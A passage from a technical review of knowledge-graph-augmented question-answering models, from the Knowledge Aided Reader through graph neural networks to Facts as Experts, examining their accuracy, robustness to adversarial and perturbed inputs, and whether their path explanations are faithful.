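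Their procedure starts from a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaces nouns and adjectives with WordNet antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then picks a fake answer of the right type, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

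For AddSent, the program tries each surviving sentence on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent uses one surviving sentence at random. Across sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 on the original questions to 36.4 on AddSent. When four of these systems switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang consider the AddOneSent figure fairer for people, since AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts and anyone can make one mistake in five.

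Wang and Jiang compared their reader with the five systems from the top 20 of the SQuAD leaderboard that had reported scores on these sets. All figures here are F1 scores.

| System | Development set | Test set | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Aided Reader | 84.9 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| R.M-Reader | 86.3 | 86.6 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| FusionNet | 83.6 | 83.9 | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| RaSoR+TR+LM | 84.0 | 84.2 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
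| SAN | 84.1 | 84.4 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 84.6 | 45.2 | 55.7 |

Wang and Jiang's own comparison lists a different test figure for QANet, 89.3. According to *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018), the model used in the adversarial tests had scored 84.6 on the clean test set, so the 89.3 probably belongs to a later leaderboard entry. QANet beats the Knowledge Aided Reader on clean questions on either figure. The other four models also beat it, with R.M-Reader 3.1 points ahead. Wang and Jiang described their reader as comparable with the best systems, which is fair for the development set but a little generous for the test set.

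The Knowledge Aided Reader came first on the altered questions. Wang and Jiang called its margin large, which is true against four of the five rivals, but it led R.M-Reader by only 1.6 points on AddSent. Jia and Liang drew their questions from a sample of 1,000, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this lead could easily be chance. Its 5.3-point lead over R.M-Reader on AddOneSent is much harder to attribute to chance.

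The reader may be robust partly because it uses WordNet, which Jia and Liang also used to write some of the misleading sentences. They examined 100 cases in which AddSent had fooled one system and found a WordNet antonym in 33. Wang and Jiang accessed WordNet through NLTK, a programming library that attaches antonyms to individual words rather than to synsets, according to teaching slides from the University of Arizona. A chain of synset relations would therefore miss the antonyms. The reader would connect "domestic" in the question to "domestic" in the passage but probably not to "foreign" in the added sentence, which would help it ignore that sentence.

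This can't be the whole explanation, because 75 of the 100 cases involved a changed name. The connections could even do harm for some names. If the added sentence replaced Brooklyn with Queens, two hops would connect the false name to the true one. Wang and Jiang did not report scores by type of change, so it isn't clear where their reader gained most.

### What the connections contributed

The most direct evidence that the graph helps comes from replacing the reader's two knowledge-aided attention layers with standard ones from earlier systems. F1 fell by 4.2 points to 80.7 on the development set, by 7.8 to 52.3 on AddSent, and by 9.1 to 63.2 on AddOneSent.

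These numbers support Wang and Jiang's main point, since the loss is about twice as large on the altered questions as on the clean ones. But some of the reader's robustness comes from the rest of its design. Even without the graph's connections, it scored slightly higher than FusionNet on both altered sets, and well above SAN and QANet.

About half of the gain on the development set appears at κ = 0, before the reader follows any relation. Words connect at this setting only if they share a synset, and F1 is 82.8, compared with 80.7 for the stripped-down version. These connections include repeated words as well as synonyms. Only the synonyms draw on knowledge from WordNet, and Wang and Jiang did not separate the two.

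The replacement also changes both how many words each word can draw on and how those words are chosen. A standard self-attention layer lets each word draw on the whole passage, whereas the knowledge-aided layer allows about two words on average. A network might benefit from such a narrow restriction whichever words it allowed, and Wang and Jiang reported no control run with randomly chosen connections. F1 moved by up to 2.1 points across different values of κ while the layers stayed the same, which is some evidence that the choice of words matters. This evidence isn't conclusive, because changing κ changed the number of connections as well as which words were connected.

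Comparing the Knowledge Aided Reader with the system of Weissenborn and colleagues is even less informative about the graph. The Knowledge Aided Reader leads by 5.2 points on the development set, 84.9 to 79.7. But Weissenborn and colleagues deliberately used a simple base, a single recurrent layer with a small network on top, and said they were not trying to compete with highly tuned systems. With the facts removed from both systems, the Knowledge Aided Reader still leads by 2.1 points. The remaining 3.1 points could come from the way each system uses its facts, or from the different graphs they use, since WordNet could suit SQuAD better than ConceptNet does.

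### Training on fewer questions

Wang and Jiang also expected a reader with general knowledge to need fewer examples. They sampled one, two, three or four training questions per passage, which gave subsets of roughly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the data. They trained their reader on each subset, along with their own re-implementations of SAN and QANet. They reported that the Knowledge Aided Reader did much better than the other two on the development set and both altered sets, but they showed the results only as curves, without exact figures. In an earlier experiment with all the data, the reader reached an F1 of 80.8 after one pass through the training questions, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF, an older system, at the end of its training.

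Their explanation is that the same connection turns up in many passages, so a few examples cover many more. The design makes this plausible because the network receives positions rather than facts, so whatever it learns about using the connection between "borough" and "Brooklyn" may carry over to any other connected pair, including pairs absent from training.

However, this experiment compares three different designs. Wang and Jiang did not train the stripped-down version of their reader on the smaller subsets, so the advantage could come from the network rather than from WordNet. Weissenborn and colleagues had made the better comparison by training one network with and without facts on different amounts of data, though on another task.

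### How explicit the reader is

People can read the Knowledge Aided Reader's connections more easily than the weights in the Knowledgeable Reader, which blends whole facts. Each connection is a pair of words, and there are fewer connections than weights. Yu, Dohan and colleagues give typical SQuAD lengths of about 250 words for a passage and 10 for a question. At 2.21 connections per word, that makes roughly 570 connections per question, compared with about 23,000 weights in the Knowledgeable Reader. But a pair holds less information than a triple because it omits how the two words are related. Someone who sees "keratin" next to "parrot" may have no idea why. The extraction program could easily record the chain linking the two words for people to read, but the network never used that chain.

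The cause test is harder to pass, because a connection makes one word available to another but learned weights determine how the reader uses it. Wang and Jiang treated this as a strength. In a sentence about a bank manager walking along the waterside, WordNet can connect "bank" to "waterside" through the wrong sense of "bank". They argued that the attention layers can discard such useless connections. If so, the list shows which connections were available to the reader, but not which ones it used. To find out whether "borough" led to "Brooklyn", a person has to inspect weights and vectors, as with the earlier systems, or delete the connection and run the reader again.

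Wang and Jiang did not report removing or changing an individual fact to see whether the answer changed. Such a test would have been easy, because the program prepares the connections in advance as a list of numbers. Deleting 21 from the set for "borough" and asking the question again would take seconds. Their evidence concerns all the connections together, or all those within a certain number of hops.

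The reader's design would limit what an edit test could find. The reader can respond only to edits that add or remove a connection. Replacing one relation with another between the same two synsets leaves the positions as they were, so the answer can't change. Deleting a relation may also have no effect if another chain connects the same words within κ hops. But a deletion can break other connections, and more connections depend on each relation as the chains get longer. For example, deleting the relation between Brooklyn and "borough" would also break the chain from Brooklyn to Queens, which could alter the answers to questions that have nothing to do with boroughs.

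People can control κ, which has a predictable effect on the number of connections. But κ applies to every word in every question at once, so it can't be used to correct a specific mistake, such as one about Brooklyn. By this standard, the synonym and antonym swap by Weissenborn and colleagues is better evidence of control.

The Knowledge Aided Reader therefore does best on the reading test and the gain test, though the gain test has little to do with being explicit. Wang may have considered the work unfinished, since he posed his open question only three months after the Florence conference, in a survey that does not cite the reader.

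### Overtaken by BERT

By then, the single-model version of BERT had scored an F1 of 91.8 on SQuAD's test set, slightly above the human score of 91.2 and more than 8 points above the Knowledge Aided Reader. Wang credited BERT's success to a network design that links distant words well, the large amount of text it trains on, and a training task that makes it use the words on both sides of a gap. He also noted that such models were too expensive for most users to train and run.

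BERT largely caught up on the misleading sentences too, without using a graph. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) reports F1 scores for BERT of 61.0 on AddSent and 71.1 on AddOneSent, against 60.1 and 72.3 for the Knowledge Aided Reader. When BERT was also trained on slightly distorted word embeddings, it reached 63.5 and 72.5, ahead of the reader on both sets. The Knowledge Aided Reader still lost the least relative to its development set score. Its F1 fell by 24.8 points on AddSent and 12.6 on AddOneSent, while plain BERT's fell by 30.4 and 20.3. Yang and colleagues linked this smaller loss to the reader's use of WordNet, and the results for its stripped-down version, which lost 28.4 and 17.5 points, support that explanation.

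Knowledge graphs now improved results on ordinary questions only slightly. KT-NET, which combined BERT with knowledge-graph embeddings, scored 92.4 on the test set, 0.6 points more than BERT alone. XLNet, a newer model trained only on text, scored 95.1.

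## Graph networks and the tests of their explanations, 2019–2021

After BERT, knowledge graphs could add little on SQuAD, and researchers who still wanted to use them turned to the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They also responded to Wang's criticism that existing systems discarded the graph's structure. Their systems retrieve a subgraph, the small part of ConceptNet surrounding one question, and process it with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between concepts.

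Of these systems, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN became standard points of comparison. Like the Knowledgeable Reader, each can display the facts with the highest attention weights, which their developers presented as a way to interpret the answer. Two other studies tested whether such networks need the facts, one by changing every fact in the graph and the other by replacing the network with a program that does little more than count links.

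### From a question to a score

All three systems join the question to each answer option, score each pair separately, and choose the option with the highest score.

A program first links words in the question and the answer option to concepts in ConceptNet. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, give the example "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", where simple matching finds "sitting", "close", "sort" and "pain", among others. "Sort" is irrelevant, and "close" could be the verb or the adjective, so this step introduces some errors before the network runs.

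The program then collects the ConceptNet paths that connect these concepts, and together the paths form the subgraph. They are up to three links long in KagNet and usually two in the others. In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) found that going out three links brings in more than 400 concepts on average. They used two links and kept the 200 most relevant concepts.

Next comes message passing. Each concept starts with an embedding, and in each round it receives a message from every neighbour. In QA-GNN, the embedding h_v of concept v changes as follows:

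h_v,new = h_v + f(Σ_u a_uv m_uv)

The message m_uv depends on the embedding of the neighbour u and the relation between u and v. The attention weight a_uv scales the message, and f is a small learned network. Each round moves information one link. If ConceptNet links "crab" to "sea" and "sea" to "salt water", the embedding of "salt water" contains some information from "crab" after two rounds.

Finally, the system combines the concepts' embeddings into one graph vector. In MHGRN and QA-GNN, a small network computes the option's score from this vector and the language model's vector for the text. KagNet brings in the text vector earlier, while building the graph vector. In all three, information from the text and the graph goes through the same learned layers, so no separate number measures the graph's contribution.

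### What sets the three apart

KagNet lists the paths between each question concept and each answer concept, then encodes each one with a recurrent network. The Multi-hop Graph Relation Network (MHGRN) instead passes messages across several links in one round, so it does not need to list the paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. QA-GNN adds the text of the question and answer option to the graph as an extra node and uses the language model to estimate how relevant each concept is.

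The official test answers for CommonsenseQA aren't public, so most of these comparisons use 1,241 questions that Lin and colleagues set aside from the training data. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on much more text, gets 68.7% of them right without a graph. In Yasunaga and colleagues' comparison, KagNet raises this to 69.0%, MHGRN to 71.1% and QA-GNN to 73.4%. On OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, RoBERTa scores 64.8%, MHGRN 66.9% and QA-GNN 67.8%.

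KagNet fits the earlier pattern in which a graph adds less to a stronger reader. It improved on BERT by 2.2 points on the official CommonsenseQA test, but when Lin and colleagues gave it RoBERTa's vectors, accuracy on the development set rose only from 77.47% to 77.56%. QA-GNN is an exception, with a gain of 4.7 points over RoBERTa.

Yasunaga and colleagues also tested models on questions containing words such as "not" and "unlikely", which the KagNet paper had listed among that model's failures. RoBERTa scored 54.2% on these questions, MHGRN 54.8% and QA-GNN 58.8%. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed the links between the text node and the rest of the graph, QA-GNN's score fell to 55.1%, which suggests that these links accounted for most of the gain.

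The QA-GNN paper also tests the model on some questions edited by hand. One asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair", with "hair brush" and "art supply" as the options. RoBERTa chose "hair brush" with or without the "not". QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply" with it and "hair brush" without it, but failed on a double negative in another question. The edits show that QA-GNN responds to the wording of a question, but because they left the graph unchanged, they can't show whether its answers follow the graph's facts.

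### The most-attended path

Lin and colleagues explain an answer by taking the pairs of question and answer concepts with the highest attention weights, then the one or two highest-weighted paths for each pair. Yasunaga and colleagues search outward from the text node along the highest-weighted links. In one example, the search leads from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to "office building", the right answer. In another, it finds "sea" and "ocean" between "crab" and "salt water".

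In *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe MHGRN, which outputs a single path. The model selects the answer concept and path length with the highest scores, then the remaining path with the highest attention weight. They argue that graph facts make trustworthy predictions possible, and give the path from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom" as natural evidence for the answer "schoolroom".

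MHGRN's own formula gives a reason to doubt that such a path identifies the facts behind an answer. The weight of a path depends on the text, the sequence of relations, and the types of the concepts at its two ends. There are only three types: a concept appears in the question, in the answer, or in neither. The weight doesn't depend on which concepts they are. Suppose the graph has these two paths:

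child → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom

desk → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom

Both "child" and "desk" appear in the question, so the two paths get the same weight, and the choice of which one to display is arbitrary. The messages differ because they start from different embeddings, but the explanation relies on the weights.

The only evidence for all these explanations was a handful of examples in which the path looked sensible, which supports their plausibility but not their faithfulness. Checking faithfulness would have required at least deleting the displayed path and running the question again, and none of the three teams reported doing so.

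### Changing every fact in the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran the first broad test of whether such systems need true facts in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each system with the original ConceptNet, froze the system so that it could not adapt, then altered every link in the graph and measured accuracy again. If the system used the facts as a person would, its accuracy should fall.

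They altered the graph in four simple ways:

- swapping the relations of two randomly chosen links
- replacing a link's relation with the least plausible alternative, as judged by a separate program trained on ConceptNet
- reconnecting a link to a concept that was not previously a neighbour
- deleting links until only 10 remained

They also used reinforcement learning to train a fifth method, a program that picks a link and replaces its relation with one of the least plausible alternatives, without changing which concepts are connected. The program gets a higher reward when the question-answering system still answers correctly, so it learns to make the facts false in ways that reduce accuracy the least.

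The learned changes made the graph much less plausible. The separate program gave ConceptNet's links an average plausibility of 0.94, and the altered links about 0.31 for MHGRN on CommonsenseQA and 0.25 on OpenBookQA. Accuracy fell far less. On CommonsenseQA, MHGRN scored 53.41% without a graph, 57.21% with the original and 55.52% with the altered one. The share of the graph's benefit that survived was

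(55.52 − 53.41) / (57.21 − 53.41) = 2.11 / 3.80, or about 56%.

On OpenBookQA the three scores were 62.0%, 68.0% and 67.7%, so 95% of the benefit remained. The same calculation gives more varied results for the other alterations.

| Graph given to MHGRN | CommonsenseQA | Benefit kept | OpenBookQA | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.21 | 100% | 68.0 | 100% |
| Learned replacement of relations | 55.52 | 56% | 67.7 | 95% |
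| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 0% | 67.3 | 88% |
| Least plausible relations | 52.22 | none | 67.6 | 93% |
| Links reconnected | 52.22 | none | 67.0 | 83% |
| All but 10 links deleted | 51.00 | none | 67.6 | 93% |
| No graph | 53.41 | – | 62.0 | – |

These percentages are rough, because the whole benefit is only about 47 questions on CommonsenseQA and 30 on OpenBookQA, but the difference between the two datasets is too large to ignore. Raman and colleagues write in their summary that a learned policy, "or even simple heuristics", can alter a graph while maintaining performance. That is true of OpenBookQA, but on CommonsenseQA every simple alteration eliminated the benefit.

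### Two datasets, two findings

The CommonsenseQA results are fairly good evidence that MHGRN used its graph. Randomly swapping the relations between links keeps the same concepts connected and the same relations present, but it removed the graph's entire benefit, so MHGRN must have relied on which relation went with which link. With nearly all links deleted, MHGRN did worse than a system with no graph. This suggests that it had come to depend on its graph, much as the entailment and SQuAD systems of Weissenborn and colleagues had come to depend on their facts.

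The learned policy's success is consistent with this, because the policy searched for the false relations that hurt MHGRN's performance least instead of choosing them at random. It shows that MHGRN can answer well from some graphs that make no sense to people, so MHGRN responds to relations but doesn't treat them as a person would. "Child AtLocation classroom" may work as a pattern associated with right answers, and replacing AtLocation with another relation may produce the same response.

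A simpler explanation for the OpenBookQA result is that MHGRN hardly used the facts. The copy of ConceptNet in Yasunaga and colleagues' experiments has about 2.5 million links. A graph with 10 links left is effectively empty for almost every question, yet MHGRN lost only 0.4 points with it.

Raman and colleagues' own control runs support this reading. When they replaced the graph vector with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4% on OpenBookQA, keeping 73% of the gain from adding the graph. It scored 65.9% with a vector of random numbers and 64.85% with random embeddings for the concepts and relations. On CommonsenseQA, the same three controls scored 53.99%, 52.48% and 54.03%, close to the 53.41% without a graph.

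Raman and colleagues describe the controls on OpenBookQA as slightly better than no graph and considerably worse than the original. But MHGRN with zeros scored closer to the full system, 1.6 points below it and 4.4 points above the system without a graph. A vector of zeros can't hold any facts, so most of the graph's apparent benefit must have another source. Adding the graph component may have changed how the rest of the system trained. Chance may also have contributed, since Feng and colleagues found that RoBERTa's OpenBookQA scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across training runs.

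Without this control, all 6 points would have seemed to come from ConceptNet's facts. The experiments with the Knowledgeable Reader and the Knowledge Aided Reader lacked this kind of control.

Raman and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects of relations and connections in two systems that recommend films and music. On the film data, swapping all the relations left both systems' scores unchanged to two decimal places, while deleting almost all the links lowered both below the score without a graph. These systems evidently needed the links between items but not the correct relations.

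### What people made of the paths

Raman and colleagues also had three people rate MHGRN's explanations. From each dataset, they took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and retrieved the highest-weighted path for every answer option, once from the original graph and once from the graph with learned changes. The raters judged whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and option (usability).

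| | CommonsenseQA, original | CommonsenseQA, altered | OpenBookQA, original | OpenBookQA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.357 | 0.199 |
| Usability | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The usability ratings for the original graph, 0.081 and 0.111, are very low on what Raman and colleagues describe as a scale from 0 to 1. On CommonsenseQA, people found paths from the altered graph slightly more useful than those from the original.

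These ratings are weak evidence. The raters' agreement was only 0.19 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. One of the published examples has a usability rating of 2.0, which doesn't fit the stated scale. If the scale went up to 2, the averages are even worse than they look. The paths also covered all the options, so most of them led to wrong answers, which may have made them less likely to look relevant. Comparing only the paths to the chosen answers would have been a fairer test of MHGRN.

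Low ratings also can't show that the paths were unfaithful. But they weaken the case for these explanations, which had relied on a few sensible-looking paths, because most paths in a larger sample apparently did not look sensible.

### Pruning the networks

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Kuan Wang and colleagues (2021) asked how much of a graph network its task requires. They retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a pruning method that sets a weight to zero during training if the network does not need it. The pruned versions scored at least as well as the originals on CommonsenseQA: 70.5% for KagNet, 72.7% for MHGRN and 73.6% for QA-GNN.

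In all three networks, the method removed almost every weight in the layers that process the concepts' initial embeddings, which the graph part needs to distinguish "crab" from "lobster". In QA-GNN, it also removed the layer for relevance scores, although Yasunaga and colleagues had found that these scores added about one point on the development set. The method kept a much larger share of the weights in the layer that encodes each link's relation and the types of the two concepts it connects.

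The pruning also removed most of the weights that QA-GNN uses to compute attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers may reduce to a simple linear function. If so, the displayed paths come from a part of the network that contributes little to its accuracy.

However, pruning took place during training, so the pruned networks are new networks. They show that this kind of system can reach the same accuracy without information about which concepts it is processing, but they don't prove that the original QA-GNN ignored its concept embeddings.

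### A count by hand

Wang and colleagues then built the Graph Soft Counter, which keeps only what the pruning had left. It gives each link a soft count w, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the link's relation and the types of the concepts at its ends. The types are the same as in MHGRN, with one more for a node that stands for the whole text, as in QA-GNN. A small network learns the soft counts. Everything after that is addition, in two rounds:

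n(v) = Σ w(e), over all links e that lead into concept v

graph score = Σ [w(e) + n(start of e)], over all links e that lead into the text node

The option's total is this graph score plus a separate score from the language model.

Lin and colleagues use the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?", with "office" as the right answer and "classroom" as one of the wrong ones. An invented graph for this question links both "adult" and "glue stick" to "office", but only "glue stick" to "classroom". It also links "adult" to "glue stick", with a soft count of 0.9. Each location link has a soft count of 0.2, and each link from a concept to the text node has 0.1. The real system also adds every link in reverse, which this example leaves out.

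For "office", the first round gives n(adult) = 0, n(glue stick) = 0.9 and n(office) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The second round adds up the three links into the text node:

(0.1 + 0) + (0.1 + 0.9) + (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.6

For "classroom", only one location link counts, so n(classroom) = 0.2 and the graph score is

(0.1 + 0) + (0.1 + 0.9) + (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.4.

If the language model scores "classroom" slightly higher than "office", 2.1 to 2.0, the totals are 3.5 for "classroom" and 3.6 for "office". The graph changes the answer because "office" has one more location link.

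### How well counting works

The following scores are for systems that use RoBERTa. The sizes leave out the language model itself.

| System | Learned numbers in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | none | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

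The counter's lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is only about 13 questions out of 1,241, too few to conclude that counting is better. On OpenBookQA, its lead depends on a correction to QA-GNN's score. Wang and colleagues reported that Yasunaga and colleagues first gave that score as 70.5%, after choosing the best version of each trained network by its test score. Choosing by the development set, as is standard, gives 67.8%. The counter still does about as well as a network nearly a thousand times its size.

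An even simpler version does almost as well. Wang and colleagues counted how often each combination of relation and concept types occurs in the subgraph and trained a small network to turn these whole-number counts into a score. This hard-count model reached 73.62% on CommonsenseQA with single links and 74.13% with chains of two links.

The Graph Soft Counter also did best when its subgraph contained only concepts from the question and the option, usually fewer than 32. Allowing up to 256 concepts lowered its score to 73.89%. It therefore reached its best accuracy without intermediate concepts such as "sea" and "ocean", which appear in QA-GNN's explanation of the crab question.

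Part of the reason may be that CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) notes that this gives ConceptNet an inherent advantage over other sources of facts on that dataset. The links between a question and its options partly reflect how people built the dataset. This can't be the full explanation, since the counter also gained 5.5 points on OpenBookQA, whose questions have a different origin.

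Wang and colleagues conclude that existing graph networks may only carry out simple reasoning such as counting. Their results firmly establish that counting is enough to match these networks on these two benchmarks, which is a slightly different claim. QA-GNN could in principle do something more elaborate without improving its accuracy. But its developers had offered higher accuracy as evidence that it reasons better over the graph, and that argument fails if a model that only counts scores as high.

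### Easy to inspect, blind to what a fact is about

The counter is the most transparent system in this group. Its graph score is a separate number that a person can trace back to individual links by addition. For this part of the score, the cause test is simple arithmetic, because anyone can work out in advance how much removing a link will change it. In the glue stick example, deleting the link between adults and offices lowers the score for "office" by exactly 0.2, which is enough to change the answer.

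Even here, a high soft count does not necessarily mean that a link helps decide the answer. Wang and colleagues published the 30 largest soft counts and wrote that a higher one means the link contributes more to the final score. The largest are for "desires" links between two concepts in the question, at 0.96 in one direction and 0.89 in the other. The largest for a link between the question and an option is only 0.31. But links within the question are normally the same for every option, so they raise all the scores equally, as the 0.9 does in the worked example, and do not affect which option wins.

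The more serious limitation is that the counter doesn't distinguish between the particular concepts that facts link. It gives (glue stick, AtLocation, office) and (glue stick, AtLocation, volcano) the same soft count, because both link a question concept to an answer concept by the same relation. It would also give a fact about where adults are found the same count as one about where glue sticks are found, although only one may bear on the question.

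The counter would therefore handle some edits well and others badly. In the glue stick example, changing the location of adults from "office" to "classroom" would correctly shift 0.2 from one option to the other. But adding an irrelevant fact, such as that adults can be found near volcanoes, would support "volcano" as much as adding a relevant fact would. Wang and colleagues did not report an edit test, so nobody knows how often either kind of edit would change an answer. Any effect would also depend on the language model's own score, which can outweigh the graph's.

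### Two replies on behalf of the networks

Raman and colleagues also suggested a more favourable reading of their results, that a system is robust if it keeps its accuracy when the graph is full of errors. Such robustness is useful where cleaning the data is impractical. ConceptNet contains noise, and they found cases in which altering the graph had accidentally corrected a bad relation.

That argument holds for accuracy, but a model with this kind of robustness is hard to control by editing its relations. If MHGRN gives almost the same answers on OpenBookQA when every relation is wrong, then correcting those relations will change almost nothing. A system could be both robust and controllable only if it ignored errors but responded to deliberate corrections, and nothing in a triple marks it as an error or a correction.

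One could also argue that altering the graph did little harm on OpenBookQA because ConceptNet is a poor match for the questions and had little to add. The result would then have no bearing on how a network uses facts that it does need. *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), whose team included two of the researchers behind the altered graphs, gives good support for this argument. There, MHGRN's graph raised RoBERTa's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 0.14 points, from 68.73% to 68.87%, and slightly lowered BERT-Base's, from 53.6% to 53.2%. Raman and colleagues had reported a 6-point gain with RoBERTa and MHGRN, so the *SalKG* result is another reason not to attribute that gain to facts.

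This reply is a reasonable defence of the network but not of its explanations. MHGRN can display a path for an OpenBookQA answer whether or not the graph influenced that answer, and a reader cannot tell from the path whether it did.

### Training a model on which facts matter

Chan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by teaching models when to use the graph and which parts to use. They first measured how useful the whole graph was by comparing the probability of the right answer from a system with the graph and from one without it. They then used erasure and other methods to measure the usefulness of each concept or path, and labelled the top 10% as useful. The KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN papers had not reported this kind of check on individual parts of the graph.

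To see how much such labels could help, they first gave the models the labels directly. With RoBERTa and MHGRN, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 73.3% to 81.4% when the model received labels for whether to use the graph, and to 98.6% when it also received labels for which concepts to use. These are upper limits, not real results, because computing the labels requires the right answer. Some of the improvement surely comes from the answer leaking through the labels.

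In the realistic version, called SalKG, the model learns to predict the labels from training questions. Its three variants learn whether to use the graph, which items to attend to, or both. The largest gain was 2.76 points on CommonsenseQA, with a simpler network that reads paths of one or two links. The gains were smaller with MHGRN.

| RoBERTa with MHGRN | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
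| Without the graph | 69.65 | 68.73 |
| With the graph, no labels | 73.14 | 68.87 |
| Learns whether to use the graph | 73.64 | 69.93 |
| Learns which concepts to use | 70.00 | 64.82 |
| Learns both | 73.37 | 70.20 |

Learning whether to use the graph helped a little, but learning which concepts to use lowered the model's score by 3 points on CommonsenseQA and 4 on OpenBookQA. Random concept labels did better than the measured ones on CommonsenseQA (73.09%) but much worse on OpenBookQA (57.60%).

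Chan and colleagues believe that the model overfits when it has to pick out useful concepts for every question, even when the whole graph is useless. Results were better when the model learned both whether the graph was useful and which concepts were, which is consistent with this explanation. Another possibility is that the labels are poor, since erasure misses facts that can substitute for each other. Either way, a trustworthy path would require the model to attend to the specific facts that matter, and attempts to make it do so failed most often.

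Research on this design continued with *Great Truths are Always Simple* (2022), which proposes a "rather simple" encoder for the same kind of subgraph, in line with the finding that large graph networks are unnecessary. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (2024) keeps the older design. It still describes the task as scoring each option with the help of a ConceptNet-style graph, and gives every concept in that graph a pre-trained embedding.

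## Memories with one slot per fact, 2020–2025

None of the graph network studies tested whether changing an individual fact changed the answers that depended on it. In *Facts as Experts*, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on a language model with a separate memory for facts. Each slot in the memory stands for one subject and relation, such as Charles Darwin and "born in". People can't read the vectors in a slot, but engineers know which triple went into it, so they can find the slot for Darwin's birthplace and replace its contents without retraining the model.

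Verga and colleagues point out that when an ordinary language model answers correctly, it may have worked the answer out, exploited a pattern in the dataset, or memorised it. Memorisation is plausible for T5, a large language model, because its training text includes many of the sources behind TriviaQA, a popular set of trivia questions.

### How Facts as Experts answers a question

The model extends Entities as Experts, an earlier BERT-style language model with a memory that holds one embedding for each of about a million entities. When a text mentions Darwin, the network forms a query from its vectors for the first and last words of the mention. It scores the query against every entity embedding and adds an attention-weighted average of the embeddings to its vectors for those words. During training, the network learns to identify the entities in Wikipedia passages, including some that the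 researchers hide, so Darwin's embedding picks up information from the sentences that mention him.

Verga and colleagues added a fact memory with 1.54 million triples from Wikidata. Triples with the same subject and relation share a slot, so the slot for the United Kingdom and "has city" can hold up to 32 cities. Each slot has a key and a value, as each fact did in the Knowledgeable Reader. The key combines the embeddings of the subject s and the relation r, and the value is the set of object embeddings o_i:

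key = W [s ; r], value = {o_1, …, o_n}

Here W is a learned matrix. The Knowledgeable Reader blends 50 or more facts for every word, whereas Facts as Experts retrieves one slot per question.

For the question "Where was Charles Darwin born?", the program adds a marker for the missing answer, and the network turns its vectors at the marker into a query. The model then selects the slot whose key has the largest dot product with the query. If the slot has several objects, attention combines their embeddings into one vector, f. Otherwise, f is the embedding of the one object.

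The graph doesn't contain every fact, so there is also an empty "null" slot. In training, the correct slot is one whose subject appears in the passage and whose objects include the hidden entity. If no such slot exists, the network should choose the null slot. The probability λ that it gives to the null slot determines how much the final answer depends on the text:

q = λ c + (1 − λ) f

The vector c is the network's own prediction of the answer, based on the question's wording and parametric memory. The model returns the entity whose embedding has the largest dot product with q.

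An invented example shows how the effect of editing a slot depends on λ. Suppose the embedding of the United Kingdom is (1, 0) and that of France is (0, 1). The network was trained on many sentences saying that Darwin was English, so c is (2, 0.5). We now change the object of Darwin's birthplace slot to France, which makes f equal to (0, 1). With λ at 0.2, q is (0.4, 0.9) and the model answers "France". With λ at 0.5, q is (1, 0.75) and the model still answers "United Kingdom", even though it retrieved the right slot, which now contains France.

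Because λ depends only on the question and the keys, editing a value can't change it. The share that goes to parametric memory therefore stays the same, however wrong that memory has become.

### What the fact memory added

The test questions come without passages. FreebaseQA contains trivia questions, and WebQuestionsSP contains everyday questions about people and places. The baseline is Entities as Experts, which has no fact memory and which Verga and colleagues trained with the same settings. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

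| Model | FreebaseQA, all | FreebaseQA, answerable from the graph | WebQuestionsSP, all | WebQuestionsSP, answerable from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities as Experts | 53.4 | 59.1 | 46.3 | 61.4 |
| Facts as Experts | 63.3 | 73.9 | 56.1 | 78.5 |

The gain is about 10 points across all questions and 15 to 17 points on those the graph can answer. One would expect this difference if the model uses the graph's facts. Graph networks gained much less on CommonsenseQA.

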